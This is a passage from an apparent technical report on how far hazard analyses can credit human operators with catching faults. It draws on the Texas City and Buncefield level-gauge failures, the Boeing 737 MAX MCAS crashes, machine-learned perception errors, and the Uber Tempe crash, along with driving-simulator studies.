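The reading moved steadily in the wrong direction, which made it more misleading than a flat reading would have been. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports BP's finding that the transmitter was completely submerged while its signal slowly dropped. Because the transmitter worked by buoyancy, once liquid covered it the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its level, and the liquid became less dense as the tower heated up. The operator at the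 control desk had taken part in four start-ups in five years and expected the level to fall as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked like a normal start-up.

Unlike the alarms on the Buncefield gauge, one of the tower's two high-level alarms did not depend on the transmitter. It should have sounded during the night, when the level passed about eight feet, but it had failed. None of the operators knew the level at which it was set to sound, so nobody noticed that it hadn't. The day operator then took the silence as confirmation that the level had gone down. A failed alarm that people believe is working can be worse than no alarm, because they can mistake its silence for independent evidence that the level is safe.

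The other alarm, which took its signal from the transmitter, came on at 03:09 and stayed on until the explosion. But operators routinely filled the tower past this alarm during start-ups, because losing the level could damage the furnace. They filled it beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the final one. The written procedure called for a level of 50%, but in practice the crew followed no set response to the alarm, so a credit of 0.1 would have been unjustified even with a perfect transmitter.

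Separate sensors can also fail together if the same people neglect both. HSE lists maintenance procedures and staff among the things that supposedly independent systems may share. At Texas City, supervisors put off repairing the transmitter because they had too little time. A supervisor also stopped technicians who had begun testing the critical alarms, again for lack of time, and then initialled the checks as complete. At Buncefield, the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch.

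The effect on a LOPA calculation can be large. Suppose the tank in the worked example has an independent alarm, but in 5% of the cases when the gauge sticks, poor maintenance has already disabled the high-level switch. The switch's PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), and an overflow becomes about six times as likely. An analyst who looked only at the wiring diagram would miss this because the diagram shows two separate instruments.

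### Whether operators cross-check

An experienced operator can look beyond one display by comparing what goes into a vessel with what comes out, listening to the plant and asking colleagues. An automatic alarm wired to a single sensor has none of these independent sources of information, which is an argument for crediting the operator as a safeguard. At both sites, however, the investigators found that the most useful checks were unavailable or that nobody completed them.

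The Texas City operator had enough data to discover the fault with a simple mass balance. At 10:10 his instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, since probably nothing was leaving, but even by these readings the unit was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. Over three hours that is about 2,000 barrels, or more than 300,000 litres, while the indicated level was falling.

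CSB found that the inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and that neither the control system nor the start-up procedure provided the balance between them. After an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, HSE had recommended showing such balances. The operator could also explain some missing liquid, because in his experience the level dropped at the start as liquid filled the pipes and other equipment. He did not know that the night shift had already filled them, because the logbook recorded only that the shift had brought some liquid into the unit.

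The Buncefield supervisors could not use the flow into Tank 912 as an independent check on its level gauge. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline filling the tank, or even of whether the pipeline was running. In theory they could work out the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but only by using the gauge that had stuck. A flat reading was not necessarily suspicious either, because a tank could receive petrol from a pipeline while supplying road tankers.

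The gauging system could have checked the gauge against information from the operators. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function in which an operator entered the intended movement of a tank, such as filling, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did not move that way. But nobody had set up the function correctly for Tank 912 that night, and the operators had not been using it as intended.

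The tower at Texas City had a sight glass, a window for checking the level directly, but it had been too dirty to read for several years, so the operator did not ask anyone to look. The operators outside did not hear the three relief valves open as the tower overflowed, probably because escaping liquid makes much less noise than escaping vapour. At Buncefield, tanker drivers and members of the public saw the vapour cloud and warned the staff, but the tank had already overflowed.

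Asking a colleague was the check that came closest to working. At about 12:40, more than half an hour before the overflow, the Texas City operator became concerned that no liquid was leaving the bottom of the tower. He sensibly discussed it with the lead operator and began to open the outlet valve, but neither man concluded that the tower was too full, and the feed kept running. The lead operator could follow the same control system from another room, so his opinion was not independent of the false level reading. The crew had also just seen the pressure rise and blamed it on overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups.

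These two disasters can't be used to estimate how often cross-checks succeed, because accident reports leave out the many times operators caught a bad reading by cross-checking. The disasters are still a reason for analysts not to claim credit for cross-checks without saying which instrument the operator will use, whether it works and what will prompt her to look at it.

Some of the Buncefield supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room and sometimes set it to remind them that a tank was nearly full. This check was independent of the tank's gauge, but the supervisors had to know the flow rate to set the clock correctly. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them. If the tank had 1,000 cubic metres of space left when the flow rose, a clock set for the old rate would have rung 42 minutes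 after the tank was full.

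## Whether the operator identifies the fault and acts correctly: the Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot who notices a fault in time, and has a working instrument to check against, can still choose the wrong remedy. Between October 2018 and March 2019, three Boeing 737 MAX crews had the same kind of fault soon after take-off. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS push the nose down. All three crews knew almost at once that something was wrong, and the first officer's instruments were reading correctly, but only one crew landed safely and the other two crashed.

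### How MCAS worked

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing countered this with aerodynamic changes and MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose, then turned it back once the angle had fallen. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.

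The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, explains that two flight control computers alternated flights, and each read the sensor on its own side. A bad sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not the next.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second. The Anchorage Daily News (2019), citing the Indonesian findings, reports that Boeing first limited the movement to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where, according to ThePrint, it could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees.

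| Time since MCAS started | Movement with a limit of 0.6° | Movement with a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6° | 0.8° |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Without a limit, the trim would move 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds. Flight recorder data from the first crash is consistent with these figures. In the first activation, the trim went from 6.1 to 3.8 units (one unit is one degree) in about 10 seconds. A later activation moved it 2 degrees in 8 seconds.

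Raising MCAS's limit made the pilot's response time matter far more. With the smaller limit, MCAS finished after 2.2 seconds, so a pilot who responded after 10 seconds faced the same imbalance as one who responded after three. With the larger limit, the slower pilot faced three times as much imbalance as the faster one.

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and it started again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released them. KNKT explains that the designers expected crews to trim the aircraft completely back to neutral each time.

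A crew that only partly reversed MCAS's nose-down trim would be further out of trim after each cycle. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. In one case on the flight recorder, MCAS trimmed 1.5 degrees nose-down in six seconds, and the captain needed about eight seconds of trimming to reverse it. At that rate, a one-second press recovered about 0.2 degrees, but it also allowed MCAS to add up to another 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim five seconds later. If the pilot had never used the switches, MCAS would have activated only once.

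### How Boeing classified a malfunction

Boeing's hazard assessment included the possibility that MCAS would run to its limit when it should not. For normal flight, Boeing classed this failure condition as "major", the class that allowed the invented trim system to depend on a single sensor. The NTSB lists four assumptions about pilots behind Boeing's assessment:

1. They readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
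2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. They act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with the FAA's rules and flight-test guidance. Boeing concluded that pilots would see the trim wheel turning, feel the column become heavy or notice the nose dropping. It also concluded that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the procedure for it. The procedure includes holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, setting two switches to "cutout" and trimming by hand with the wheel.

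Boeing tested how pilots responded in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots' cues were the turning trim wheel, the heavier column and the sinking nose. But Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots got none of the alerts that such a reading causes.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to assess the response to an MCAS malfunction "regardless of underlying cause". That fits aviation's definition of a failure condition, which leaves out the cause. The definition works well for assessing how far the nose will drop, but poorly for assessing whether a pilot will understand why, because the pilot's cues depend on the cause. A stuck relay would have given pilots little to notice besides a moving trim wheel. A false sensor reading moved the wheel too, but it also set off several alarms about other problems.

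The larger authority should have prompted Boeing to repeat the assessment, and accounts differ on whether it did so properly. The NTSB reports that after a revision in March 2016, pilots evaluated MCAS again in a motion simulator and Boeing left the hazard class unchanged. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing failed to re-run safety assessments on the updated logic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. ThePrint says Boeing rated the risk of a malfunction at low speed as only "minor", so it needed no new analysis or simulator tests. These accounts could partly agree if pilots flew the revised version without letting a malfunction run to its new limit.

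### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

In 2012, early in the aircraft's development, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. He or she described the condition as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) made this public after the crashes and compared it with the four seconds that federal guidelines assume. (That is one second to recognise a violent fault plus the usual three-second delay.)

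Fortune (2020) quotes an email of 1 November 2012 about the result, in which one Boeing employee told another that "the reaction time was long". According to CBS News, six internal reports over several years mentioned the test, but Boeing never told its customers or the FAA about it. Aviation Week reports that Boeing eventually decided pilots could react within four seconds, which was one reason for the "major" classification.

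One slow response in a simulator trial is strong evidence against slow responses being very rare. If only one pilot in 1,000 took that long, a test with 20 pilots would include such a pilot about 2% of the time, so a manufacturer who sees one slow response early on should suspect that there are many more. However, one response cannot show how most pilots would behave, and a simulator trial during development may have had faults of its own.

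The pilot was also a professional tester in a simulator, so ordinary crews dealing with other alerts might well take longer. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

### One false reading and several alarms

The captain's angle-of-attack sensor fed other systems as well as MCAS. It contained two devices that separately measured the angle of the same vane. One sent its signal to the stall-warning computer. The other sent its signal to the air-data unit, which uses the angle to correct the speed and altitude readings and also passes it to the flight control computer. When the vane's reading was false, the stall warning, the speed and altitude readings, and MCAS all went wrong.

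The table shows when the effects appeared on Lion Air flight 610, counting from the moment the nosewheel left the runway. The times come from the flight recorders, as reported by KNKT.

| Effect of the false reading | When the crew had it |
|---|---|
| The captain's control column shakes, as it would before a stall | At once |
| "IAS DISAGREE": the two pilots' airspeeds differ | First officer reports it after 9 seconds |
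| "ALT DISAGREE": the two pilots' altitudes differ | First officer reports it after 37 seconds |
| MCAS lowers the nose | After about 2 minutes, when the flaps are fully up |
| A light warns of a fault in the system that makes the column feel heavier | First officer mentions it after 2 minutes 42 seconds |

Boeing's simulator pilots had to diagnose only the problem in the fourth line. The real crew had already been working on an airspeed problem for two minutes when the stabiliser moved. The shaking column suggested an approaching stall, which pilots normally correct by lowering the nose, but the aircraft was already flying fast. About a minute after take-off, the captain asked for the first steps of the "Airspeed Unreliable" procedure, which crews are supposed to know by heart. Nearly four minutes passed before the first officer found the checklist and began to read it aloud.

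The checklist was poorly suited to identifying the fault anyway. In one step, pilots compare airspeeds with the aircraft stable and in trim, which was impossible while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser. Under that step, a difference of more than 20 knots indicates an unreliable instrument, but the two pilots' airspeeds differed by only about 15. Even a crew that finished the checklist might have decided that both airspeeds were usable, and it would still have had a runaway stabiliser.

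The first officer also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. KNKT points out that the controller's altitude came from the aircraft's own equipment, and that the radar showed speed over the ground, so neither answer could show which instrument was right. The calls also created more work, because the controller gave the crew eight changes of heading after they reported a flight control problem. Pilots who later flew the accident scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator said that the radio calls added significantly to their workload.

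An alert for the sensor fault, "AOA DISAGREE", should have appeared on both pilots' displays when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. On this flight they differed by about 21 degrees, but the display software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

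The missing alert might not have saved the flight directly, because its checklist gave the crew no action to take, but it would have been more useful to the mechanics. A maintenance team had fitted the faulty sensor in Bali the day before, and the test after installation did not reveal its 21-degree error. KNKT thinks the crew of the next flight would probably have reported an "AOA DISAGREE" message, which would have led the mechanics to check the sensor's values.

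The NTSB compares the crews' difficulty with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed probes, and a succession of failure messages did not help the crew work out what was wrong. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and make them respond late or in the wrong order. The agency concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered this effect, and recommended that manufacturers assess together all the alerts that a failure can cause.

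### The crew that landed safely

On 28 October 2018, the evening before the first crash, the same aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The captain's control column started shaking just after take-off and continued for 96 minutes. He compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly.

Then MCAS started to lower the nose. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose and trim as needed. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided that the stabiliser was running away and set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout, about eight minutes after take-off. A few minutes later he switched the trim back on, but MCAS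 activated again almost immediately, so he cut out the trim again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

This is the best evidence for Boeing's assumptions. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it, but they found the remedy that Boeing expected them to use. However, the captain took far longer than four seconds to identify the fault. The first activation alone lasted 10 seconds, and two more followed before he identified it.

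He also had advantages that a hazard analyst could not count on. Before departure, an engineer had told him about the aircraft's recent instrument faults and the sensor replacement, which KNKT thinks may have helped him. A third pilot was watching while the other two worked.

After landing, the captain recorded the speed and altitude alerts and the warning light about column feel in the maintenance log, but did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. Somebody had set the switches back to normal. In a separate report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". Staff acknowledged that report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

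### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew took off with no recorded discussion of the earlier problems. When the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for about 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again after eight seconds and began to trim nose-up after 11. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS, but he had no way of knowing this. The crew later retracted the flaps again, and MCAS resumed.

For more than five minutes, the captain then did much of what Boeing had assumed pilots would do. The recorder shows 21 activations before he gave up control. He countered each with the trim switches, usually within seven seconds, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. But as far as the recordings show, neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, and they never used the cutout switches.

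The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had been reading the checklist and talking to air traffic control, and the captain did not tell him that the aircraft needed repeated nose-up trim. KNKT could not determine why. The captain may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to say so, or may have assumed that the first officer would notice.

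The trim stood at 5.4 units soon after the handover. A lower number means more nose-down trim:

| Time before the recording ends | MCAS runs for | Trim after that | First officer then trims nose-up for | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 s | 8 s | 3.4 units | 1 s | Not given |
| 39 s | 3 s | 2.9 units | 4 s, after a first press of 1 s | 65 lb |
| 27 s | 8 s | 1.3 units | 2 s | 82 lb |
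| 11 s | 4 s | 0.3 units | 2 s | 93 lb |
| 1 s | Until the end | Not given | – | – |

MCAS ran for 23 seconds in the first four activations, and the first officer trimmed back for 10. He put most of his effort into pulling the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also interrupted nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to lower the nose when a pilot is pulling back towards a stall. Moving the controls in the usual direction, the response described in Boeing's first assumption, therefore opposed the stabiliser without stopping it.

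### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain's column shook, and the speeds and altitudes on the two sides disagreed. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after it stopped, but reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS ran again. He reversed all of this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

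The crew then identified the right switches. They discussed the cutout, and the recorder data suggest that they used it. They had a better chance of finding and using the switches than the Lion Air crews, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and included instructions to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

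But the cutout switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, so when the crew stopped MCAS, they also lost the easiest way to undo the trim it had already applied. The procedure's steps, as listed by the NTSB, do not include first trimming electrically back to neutral. The pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level, and according to KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary findings, they found that trimming by hand did not work.

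The recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably no longer in cutout. Five seconds later MCAS ran again, and the nose went down.

| Step that Boeing assumed | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot immediately trims away the heavy forces | The crew trimmed back, but the column became too heavy | Trimmed after 11 seconds and kept up with MCAS until the handover | Trimmed after about 12 seconds and only partly |
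| The crew recognises a runaway stabiliser | After three activations | No sign of it on the recordings | Apparently after two activations |
| The crew uses the cutout switches | Yes, about eight minutes after take-off | No | Yes, but probably reversed it before the crash |
| The crew trims by hand | Yes, until landing | No | Tried, but found that it did not work |

### Whether the crews should have recognised it

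In Boeing's defence, every 737 pilot had to know the runaway stabiliser procedure by heart. The two cutout switches are next to each other behind the thrust levers, and a crew that used them promptly would have stopped MCAS for good. Crews can also manage a false stall warning when it occurs by itself. KNKT cites Boeing's records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the control column shook, and in 29 of them the crew is known to have returned, diverted or continued to the destination.

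KNKT also criticises the crew of flight 610. The first officer did not know the first steps of the airspeed procedure, and trainers had previously noted his difficulty handling the aircraft. The captain and first officer each concentrated on their own task and did not share what they knew.

The dispute sharpened after Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself, because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out. The following month the NTSB (2023) added more comments and repeated that the report paid too little attention to human performance. AVweb's *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia’s Max 8 Accident Findings* reports that the NTSB called "misleading" the finding that Boeing had not given crews the documentation they needed to respond to MCAS. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA,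 also responded, in *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). AirInsight describes the BEA's comments as critical too, and adds that the final report differed significantly from the draft.

Ethiopia and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from production, while the NTSB believed that a foreign object, probably a bird, had knocked off the vane. The cause made no difference to the crew, but it matters to a designer because a bird will usually hit one sensor, whereas a production fault could affect both and weaken the protection from comparing them.

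The NTSB's criticism of Ethiopia is compatible with its earlier criticism of Boeing, because a manufacturer can be wrong to assume that no crew will make a mistake even when better training would have prevented it. The first officer of flight 610 had a valid licence and had passed his latest check two months before. If analysts may not assume exceptional skill, their analysis has to account for pilots like him.

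The runaway procedure also matched this fault less well than its name suggests. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* movement, but MCAS stopped at its limit or whenever the pilot trimmed, then waited five seconds, so each correction seemed to work. A moving trim wheel was also normal, because the 737's ordinary speed trim function turns it, most often during take-off, climb and go-around. The captain who landed safely afterwards described the fault as speed trim going the wrong way, a sensible guess from someone who did not know MCAS existed.

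Three flights are a small sample, but their outcomes are inconsistent with a dependable safeguard. If crews mishandled this fault only once in 10,000 times, the chance of two crashes in three flights would be about three in 100 million. At 95% confidence, the three flights imply that crews fail at least one time in seven. The true rate could be somewhat lower, because investigators hear about every crash but may never learn of a crew that coped, especially if the captain's log entry is incomplete, as the Lion Air captain's was.

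*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that both Boeing and the FAA have suggested the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations themselves needed to be fixed. The Indonesian findings, as quoted by AirlineRatings, were similar. Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", and a single sensor had met every requirement on the basis of those assumptions.

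### The redesign

Boeing changed MCAS and says that it now activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle, and always stays within a limit that the pilots can override with the column. These changes correspond to the first three safety issues in the review by the FAA (2022): the single sensor, the repeated commands and the trim authority. A board of advisers examined the new design separately in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

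Comparing the two sensors would alone have kept MCAS off and prevented the unwanted trim on all three flights, because the readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. One bad sensor now disables MCAS for a while, but MCAS matters only at high angles of attack that an airliner seldom reaches.

The other two changes help if the comparison fails, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same direction. With MCAS limited to a single activation, a pilot who trims back for one second no longer triggers another 2.5 degrees of nose-down stabiliser movement. And if the column can always overcome the stabiliser, she can keep the aircraft under control without knowing what has failed. She still has to pull back on the column, but no longer has to choose between three checklists while the trim gets worse.

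None of this stops the column from shaking or the airspeeds from disagreeing when a sensor fails. Boeing also corrected the software so that "AOA DISAGREE" would work without the optional gauge, and revised its manuals and training. In December 2022 the US Congress required two more changes to the MAX family. Aircraft must have an additional angle-of-attack value calculated from other data, which can help identify the faulty sensor when two disagree, and a way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft need both changes from one year after the MAX 10, the longest version, is certified, and aircraft already in service need them from three years after.

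## Machine-learned functions: errors without a broken part

Comparing two sensors would have kept MCAS off, but such a comparison helps much less when a function can go wrong while all its parts are working. Functions built with machine learning often go wrong this way.

Engineers write the rules of an ordinary program. For a machine-learned function, they collect examples, such as millions of labelled pictures of roads, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Suppose such a program, using a car's camera, labels a woman in a wheelchair under a large umbrella as a parked trailer. The lens is clean, the picture is sharp, and the computer has carried out every instruction correctly. A monitor that checks for dead sensors, frozen signals or corrupted memory would find no fault, so no alert would sound. Unless a second system interprets the same scene,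 only the driver can catch the error.

### Faults and performance limitations

ISO 26262, which defines the controllability classes, covers faults, meaning parts that have broken or were built or programmed wrongly. A broken torque sensor in a power-steering system is one example. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design or technology is not good enough for the situation. The trailer label is a *performance limitation* of this kind. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

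Performance limitations can easily cause more dangerous errors than hardware faults do. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 10 hours, and its camera program misreads one such pedestrian in 100,000. The car then makes a dangerous mistake once in a million hours. That is 100 times the rate of dangerous hardware failures that ISO 26262 allows at ASIL D, its strictest level, and more reliable hardware would not reduce the number of misread pedestrians.

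ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to the AI components inside a car. It addresses errors in those components, but credit for driver supervision still comes from the analysis of the whole vehicle, so the detection assumption remains in that analysis.

Analysts also struggle to list these errors in advance, as a failure modes and effects analysis requires. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that the anomalous behaviour of a learned function "may not be identified, or even identifiable", and suggests extensive stress testing instead. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes that analysts ask whether errors in the output follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, and whether performance collapses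 just outside the conditions the designers planned for. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary air traffic control assistant and does not test it on a real one.

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, describe current safety assurance for avionics as relying on handing control to a person when there is a problem. They expect future systems, especially in cockpits with fewer pilots, to need automation that handles problems itself. When a program confidently mislabels a pedestrian, nothing prompts the handover, so the person has to start it.

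### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself along mapped routes while an operator sat at the wheel. It had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

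The sensors found the woman in good time, but the software never worked out what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
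| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object each time it reclassified her. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

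The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

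The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake about two seconds before impact. At that moment the system still classified the woman as a bicycle and predicted that it would continue along the next lane.

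Even an attentive operator would have faced a difficult judgement. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. A car that is about to brake for a pedestrian looks the same from the driver's seat as one that has failed to recognise the pedestrian. An operator who waited to find out would have used up part of her two to four seconds.

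The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The hazard was already known. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

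Uber had removed other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Both decisions made the company rely more heavily on one person's attention. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings to check that the operators were paying attention.

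The crash is weak evidence about how well attentive people catch perception errors, because this operator was not looking. Uber's later changes are more informative. The company put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also made three changes that work even if nobody in the car is watching. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, phased out the one-second delay and had the software keep an object's past locations after reclassifying it.

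### Silent failures in driving simulators

Many experiments on automated driving measure how people respond when the car alerts them to take over. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025), for example, uses a simulator to estimate whether drivers cope with operating limits and system failures, but a sound and a display message signal when to act.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) left out any such signal. They used a moving simulator to test 48 drivers who knew driver-assistance systems well. On one drive, each driver met six hazards that the car did not respond to, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked car. The drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 reported events (about 15%). For a single fault, an 85% success rate would be below the 90% required for the C2 controllability class.

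The true rate on a road could well be worse, because each driver had already practised one silent failure and the test failures came a few minutes apart. The simulator also counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel, then paused and skipped the rest of the event. The average lead time was about 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres, so some of the successes might have ended in a collision.

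In Wang and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, although with 24 drivers in each group the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 40. The odds were also about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for those that started out hidden.

The experiment also tested displays that could cue drivers to errors. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box visibly signalled an error. Others saw the car's planned path, and a third group saw both. The boxes alone improved how drivers rated their awareness of the situation, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on takeovers. Both displays that included the planned path raised drivers' trust in the car by 15 to 21 points compared with no display, even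 though the car failed six times. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Even so, a manufacturer could not use higher trust as evidence that drivers catch more errors.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and automation. The 24 participants overtook other traffic at 50 km/h with no control over the pedals. On each of eight automated runs, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, driver and automation both steered continuously, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed against it.

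Drivers reacted much faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, when they shared the steering continuously, and their closest approach to the motorcyclist was less critical. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers defined the start of the driver's response differently in the two modes. The result still fits the idea that people notice a wrong action sooner when they can feel it in their hands, as with the pilots who rested their hands on the control column in icing.

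George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they had predicted. For a hazard analysis, this means that a questionnaire in which drivers say they feel in charge is poor evidence that they will catch a silent failure. The participants were young people from a university who knew that the automation might cause collisions, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

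### Driver-supervised systems on the road

Cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises have been on sale for years. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. It recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not.

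NHTSA, which can order recalls, has since taken a similar view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver-supervised system. When NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, it had counted 211 frontal crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began another, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's more capable supervised software had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes.

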